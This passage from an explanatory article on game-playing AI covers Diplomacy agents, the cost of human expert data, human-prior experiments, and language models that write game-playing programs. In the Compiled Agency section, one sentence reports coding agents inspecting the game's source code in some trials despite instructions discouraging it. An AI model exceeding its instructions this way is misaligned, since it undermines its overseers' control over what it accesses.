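| DORA | none | 13% | 13% | 32nd |
| DNVI | starting weights only | 15% | not tested | |
| DNVI-NPU | starting weights, and human-like move suggestions throughout | 20% | not tested | |
| BRBot | best reply to the imitated policy | 18% | 23% | 6th |
| Diplodocus-Low | penalty, including some very small λ | 29% | 26% | 3rd |
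| Diplodocus-High | penalty, with larger λ only | 28% | 27% | 1st |

As in StarCraft, starting weights alone helped little. DNVI drifted away from human play as it trained and scored only two points more than the agent trained from scratch. The penalty, which applies throughout training, helped much more.

The scores against people have standard errors of three to four points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large for these two problems to explain, and Diplodocus also did better than DORA in matches between programs.

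### The argument, and what expert data costs

Silver and colleagues argue for training from scratch because human records may impose a ceiling on performance. In Go, they found that reinforcement learning alone took "just a few more hours to train" than learning from expert play and had "much better asymptotic performance". Vinyals and colleagues found human data "critical in achieving good performance" in StarCraft and called the discovery of new strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration". Irpan argues that unless a team is training from scratch as a research challenge, "there usually aren't reasons to discard warm-starting from a good base policy".

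These positions conflict less than they seem to. Imitation alone does limit how strong an agent can become, but AlphaStar rose well above its imitated policy once reinforcement learning began. A permanent penalty or reward can still pull the agent toward human play, though more weakly. Several teams have limited this effect. EA's goalkeeper team dropped its recordings after the first reset in each phase of training, and Han and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first four minutes of each game. No published experiment has removed the penalties and rewards based on human play late in a full-size StarCraft run to see whether the agent gets stronger, which would settle the matter for that game.

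Irpan also argues that getting from nothing to fairly good is harder than getting from there to professional level. DeepMind needed almost three years of research before an early AlphaStar beat a professional who was not playing his usual race. After seven more days of training, it beat another professional who was playing his main race. If Irpan is right, expert data helps most when a team does not yet know whether its method works. Go developers no longer have that problem, since KataGo's published method works starting from random play.

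The training bill for AlphaStar excludes the human players' time. At ten minutes a game, with two players in each, the 971,000 games took about 324,000 player-hours, or 37 years of continuous play. At an assumed $15 an hour, that time would cost $4.9 million, more than the estimated rental price of AlphaGo Zero's short run. That figure excludes the years the players spent becoming good, and the games that DeepMind filtered out by taking only players in the top 22 per cent. Adding the 37 years to the sample count would barely change it, because the league's 12 agents played about 13,000 years in total.

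Learning from records of expert play takes little computation. Tencent's main imitation run used 144 GPUs for 43 hours, or about 258 GPU-days, less than 3 per cent of the project's total computation. Preparing the records took more work, because the same recorded click can mean "attack" or "gather here" depending on the unit and the target, and the team had to resolve these cases before training.

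DeepMind and Tencent did not pay for the players' time, because people had played StarCraft for their own reasons and its publisher had released recordings of the games. A new game has no such archive, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their method applies only where a large set of demonstrations exists.

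## What human learners and pretrained models already know

Most people can play a new game tolerably well within minutes, even with no archive of expert play, because they bring knowledge from outside the game. Some recent programs do something similar by building on language models, which have already learned from enormous amounts of text.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, paid people online to play one of four Atari games, which they had never played before. The players knew only which keys to use, and they played for at least 15 minutes. Frostbite had 71 players, and the other games had 18 or 19 each. People outscored Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of DQN, in Frostbite and Venture however long it trained, but the agent eventually outscored them in Amidar and Stargunner.

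People did better than random play within a minute. In three of the four games, they matched the score of DeepMind's human tester within 15 minutes, although the tester had practised for two hours. In all four, they took a few minutes to pass the score DDQN reached after 25 million frames, or 115 hours of play.

These curves slightly overstate the players' performance relative to the tester's, because each one shows a person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. Tsividis and colleagues also call the comparison in hours unfair, since people already have a working visual system and the agent has to learn to see. They therefore also compared rates of improvement at points where people and the agent had equal scores. They could not do this for Venture, because people almost immediately scored higher than DDQN did at 10 to 40 million frames.

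To find out what knowledge the players were using, the team gave three more groups of 63 to 72 people a different start in Frostbite, a game with ice floes, birds and fish.

| Start | Mean score in the first episode |
|---|---|
| Normal | 356 |
| Animals blurred into generic shapes | 417 |
| After watching another player for 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| After reading the instruction manual | 1,848 |

Blurring the animals made no significant difference. Players who had first watched someone play or read the manual began at about the level that others reached after five minutes of play. The manual describes the rules and the goal, so its readers were not simply copying someone's moves. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that people build a mental model of how the game works and use it to choose their actions.

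### Hiding what is familiar

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed familiar features from a browser game one at a time. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Nobody told the players the goal or the dangers, and the only reward came at the end. Each version had the same layout and a new group of 120 players.

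| What the version hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
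| Platforms and ladders all looked different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hid which things were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

General assumptions mattered more than specific facts. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes.

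The full game was too hard for the agents of the time, so the team tested an agent on a smaller one. People finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another group played a version with new textures that hid what the objects were, and took two minutes and 6,500 presses. An agent with a curiosity bonus took about 4 million actions on each version.

In further tests on small games, the agent's results did not change significantly when the team hid the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces. But the agent needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere on the screen, so even before training it processes things that look alike in the same way. The results are averages of five successful runs and exclude any failed runs.

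The results give a rough estimate of how much visual knowledge helps. In the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. In the larger one, hiding every visual clue made people 11 times slower. If the same factor applied to the small game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as people without those clues. Those people would still know that things fall, that the left arrow moves left and that games have goals. The factor of 11 is probably too low, because many players gave up on the hardest version even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

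Blurring the animals in Frostbite did not hurt players' performance, but turning objects into blocks in this study's game more than doubled the time players took. The difference is probably that the objects' meanings were more useful in this game. A player who sees a key knows to look for a door. Nearly everyone reached the key first when the pictures were visible, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks. In Frostbite, birds push the player around, which players would not guess from what they know about birds. The blurred version also still showed recognisable ice floes, water and igloos.

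Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess and ended the game, missing the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The first game of something new

Board games test a different kind of knowledge, because a player can read the rules in full before starting. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variations on games like tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They changed the board size, how many pieces in a row were needed, who could move twice, and whether completing a line won or lost.

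In one experiment, 302 people played one another at 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, once per game, for 1,808 matches in total. The researchers compared the 9,892 moves with the predictions of three models. The first, called the Intuitive Gamer, scores each legal move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely, and searches no further ahead. The second searches about five moves deep with a more refined scoring rule, and the third plays randomly.

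The one-move model fitted people's play best. On average, it assigned people's moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper search did, and it was the largest component of the best mixture of models in 37 of the 41 games.

In another experiment, 238 participants read the rules of games before playing them and estimated how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win. A model that played about six quick games against itself with the one-move rule accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in these judgements. Half of the participants' answers predicted the other half's about as well. The figure was 65 per cent with the deeper search and 60 per cent with Monte Carlo tree search, although tree search examined nearly 10,000 times as many positions. The participants' judgements were also reasonably accurate. In the 78 games that the researchers could solve, the true result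 accounted for 62 per cent of the variation.

People can work out a rough scoring rule from the rules of a game, so they play sensibly in their first game with very little lookahead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose a move. AVI, which looks one move ahead, also uses little lookahead, but it has to learn its values from many games.

The evidence covers only games in which players place pieces on a grid, and most participants probably knew games of this type. The one-move model fitted less well in games where completing a line meant losing, and deeper models fitted about as well as it did late in a match. Collins and colleagues did not study how people improve with practice, so their results do not explain how beginners become experts.

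### How fair is the comparison?

These studies weaken any comparison based on hours of play. A 25-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 146,000 hours in which to learn about objects, gravity and other people's intentions. DDQN's full training on an Atari game uses 920 hours of play. If the person's whole life counts as training, the agent used less than a hundredth as much experience. The estimate of 50,000 games for Lee Sedol also leaves out his teachers and the books and game records he studied. An agent trained from scratch has to learn everything, including how to see, from the game it plays.

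A person's earlier experience helps with every later task, while an agent trained from scratch must start over with each new game. The gap in sample efficiency between them therefore measures how much training an agent could save on the next game if it started with the right knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) takes this view. It uses deep reinforcement learning only to measure how valuable human-like knowledge could be, not as a serious account of how people learn.

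The agent EMPA starts with general concepts for describing a game. A description lists the kinds of objects, how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and how a player wins or loses. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA looks for the most probable one, based on how well each explains the events so far and how plausible it was beforehand. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch. It then searches for a winning plan by using the best description to simulate the game.

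The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 small video games. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels an agent won times the number of levels it won per step. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels within 1,000 steps, an efficiency of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. DDQN won two levels in 250,000 steps and had won no more by one million steps. Even if only the first 250,000 steps count, its efficiency is 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

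EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, a point at which DDQN is still choosing mostly at random. EMPA failed in many games that needed several steps in the right order when its planned exploration was replaced with random exploration.

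EMPA had a large advantage because its designers wrote its concepts in the same language as the games, so a correct description of each game was always available. It also received a list of objects instead of an image. The experiment shows that a few hundred steps can be enough for a learner with the right concepts, but not how a machine could acquire those concepts.

### Reasoning models as players

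A large language model may have picked up such concepts from text. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on games of the same family. At each step, a model read a list of coloured objects and their positions, then chose an action. Its weights never changed, so everything it learned about a game was in the text of the conversation. The researchers compared the models with 32 people who played while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

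| Player | Share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the best of the eight models | 65% |
| EMPA | 64% |
| DDQN | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model | 11% |

The pretrained models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while DDQN and EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more. But people needed fewer steps for each later win on the same level, a median of 32, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. This was partly because smaller models repeated their first winning route even after describing a shorter one.

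People and models played under different conditions. People saw a moving picture and had 60 seconds per level, while the models could think between steps. The models' instructions also included general hints about how such games work. Botos and colleagues hid the objects' names from both groups, so a model could not recognise a key from its label.

### Programs that language models write

Calling a large model at every step is slow and expensive, so several groups have instead asked the model to write a program that plays the game and to improve the program after seeing how it plays. The finished program runs without the model.

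Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to develop programs that play three Atari games. Each program received the position, size and speed of each object instead of pixels. The model revised it over 20 rounds, using a record of recent play and written feedback on a longer game.

| Game | Written program | DQN | PPO | Human tester |
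|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 minutes) | 20 (10 hours) | 19 (2.4 hours) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1.5 hours) | 302 (27 hours) | 443 (3.1 hours) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 minutes) | 1,383 (27 hours) | 939 (5.7 hours) | 1,669 |

The time savings depend on the baseline. Kuang and colleagues note that a faster reinforcement learning set-up, which runs 32 copies of the game, scores about 450 on Breakout in 33 minutes.

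The savings in experience also look smaller when the program is compared with BBF, a newer agent. The program took about 86,000 steps, at about 4,300 a round, to reach a score of 353 in Breakout. BBF started from random weights, learned from pixels and scored 342 after 100,000 steps. Unlike BBF, the model also had help from the researchers, who had divided the program into parts, described the game's rules and suggested cutting a tunnel through the bricks.

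In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave the model less game-specific help. They told it the actions and the format of the object list, but not the rules or the goal. After each episode, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read the record and rewrote the program. One run on each of six Atari games took 120 calls and 487,000 tokens in total, with fewer than 60,000 environment steps in most games.

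The programs scored higher than PPO trained for 100,000 steps in all six games. Compared with PPO trained for 20 million steps, they scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby and lower in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. PPO is a weak baseline at 100,000 steps because it discards its experience after a few uses. Ahmed and colleagues also report the best single episode of each run, which favours a method with uneven results.

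In Pong, the first programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and arrived late. One revision aimed the paddle at where the ball would be five steps later and halved the tolerance for error. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode, after 25,312 steps in total. The model's instructions for every game already included advice to act on where things are going, so the idea did not come from experience alone. Most revisions did not help. In 72 per cent of episodes, the program scored below the run's best so far, so keeping the best version was essential.

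A program can also handle changed rules with little new learning. The team wrote programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and then changed the game's physics. The same programs still worked with stronger gravity, air drag and narrower gaps. They failed when the team reversed gravity, and adjusting only the numbers in the programs did not fix that.

A language model may already have read a great deal about Pong and Space Invaders. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) avoided this problem by using an unpublished dungeon game. A coding agent received a description, an interface and an empty file, and worked for as long as it chose. The researchers then tested its program on 80 unseen versions of the game.

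| Model | Games won | Cost per session | Cost per game won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8% | $72.80 | $1.07 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.6% | | $0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | $14.85 | $0.19 |

When agents wrote the program in one attempt without trying the game, even the best model averaged at most 27 per cent. Access to the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, so the agents learned much of what they needed by experimenting. In 30 of 292 trials, agents looked at the game's source code despite instructions that discouraged it, but this gave them no significant advantage.

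Huang and Xiao also tested StarCraft II. Three Astra sessions produced programs that won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games against the built-in Elite bot. Programs developed against the strongest built-in bot, which cheats, won 16, 5 and 12 against it. The programs were specialized to their opponent, and those developed against the Elite bot won at most one of six games against the strongest bot. AlphaStar trained without human games had ended up below the Very Easy bot after 10 billion steps. The full AlphaStar was far stronger than any of these bots, though, and nobody tested the written programs against ranked human players.

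Results varied widely between sessions. In the strategy game Civilization, one GPT-5.6-sol session ran for about 190 hours and produced a program that won none of its 16 test games, while programs from two other sessions with the same model won 12 and 16.

Coding agents can also write a learning system instead of a player. Huang and Xiao cite 2026 work by Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan, whose agents wrote an AlphaZero-style self-play system for Connect Four that performed about as well as an external solver. Here the model's knowledge saves research time, but the program still has to play its own training games.

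### Watching, and practising on invented games

*From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes PlaySmith, a system that starts from recorded gameplay instead of lists of objects. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, labels objects in recordings of six episodes so that a small local network can learn to find them. The system then matches each recorded action with the movement that followed, which helps separate what the player causes from what happens anyway. From this, the model writes one program that predicts the objects' next positions and another that uses those predictions to test action sequences and plays the best one.

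On eight browser games, scored so that random play gets 0 and a controller that can read the game's internal state gets 1, PlaySmith averaged 0.30. The same model choosing every action itself averaged 0.10 and took 4.5 seconds per step, compared with 0.3 seconds for PlaySmith. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.71 with PlaySmith. When the team kept the recordings but shuffled the action labels, the predictions became much worse. PlaySmith has not been tested against a reinforcement learning agent on these games.

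In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead of asking it for a program. They trained two vision-language models on 6,044 recordings of play, totalling 16.4 hours, from 172 games. The models then practised with PPO in 16 small games that the team had built around common skills such as aiming, driving and navigation. They practised for 51,200 episodes of at most 50 turns each, which is at most 142 hours of play at the recordings' pace of 0.2 seconds a turn.

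The team tested the models on 300 tasks in Minecraft, a building and survival game that was not among the 16. The smaller model's success rate was 9.2 per cent before this training, 10.5 after the recordings and 38.3 after practice in the invented games. The best competing system reached 23.3. Nearly all of the gain was in combat, where success rose from 12.5 to 52.3 per cent during practice. In gathering resources it rose only from 6.6 to 10.4, below the competing system's 13.9. The invented games therefore taught skills that transferred to Minecraft, but mainly skills similar to those practised.

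### Who pays for the knowledge

The small numbers of environment steps in these studies exclude the pretraining that gave the models their knowledge. Pretraining used text and images instead of games, so it can't be converted into environment steps. Researchers can add its price or its operation count to the total for a game, but they have to decide how much of it to assign to that game.

PlaySmith gives a simple example of how a cost paid in advance can pay off. Building the programs for one game took an average of 507,400 input tokens, and playing afterwards took none. The model that chose every action itself used 1,527,500 tokens over ten episodes, or 152,750 per episode. The break-even point is

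507,400 / 152,750 ≈ 3.3 episodes

so PlaySmith becomes cheaper during the fourth episode. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. If they cost four times as much, the break-even point falls to about 2.8 episodes, since building took 23,200 output tokens and direct play took 15,650 per episode. Neither figure includes the GPU time for training the network that finds the objects.

Individual games differed widely from the average. The programs broke even within the first episode in Chrome Dino but needed nearly 12 episodes in Doodle Jump and Little Ski, more than the ten that Tong and colleagues tested. Huang and Xiao's cost per win also depends on the number of games. Astra's $0.19 is the cost of a session divided by its wins in 80 test games, so a test of 800 games would have reduced it to about two cents.

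The same calculation applies to pretraining, with different games in place of repeated episodes. Suppose a company pretrains a model for $380 million, Epoch AI's starting estimate for the most expensive run of 2025, and then spends $15 on each new game. Training a separate agent from scratch costs $8,000, as Ataraxos did. Ignoring differences in playing strength, the pretrained model becomes cheaper after

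380,000,000 / (8,000 − 15) ≈ 48,000 games

Nobody would pretrain such a model only to play games. If games made up one per cent of its use, their share of the cost would be $3.8 million and the break-even point about 480 games. The $15 also comes from developers' token prices, which probably already recover part of the pretraining cost, so adding the full share would count some of it twice.
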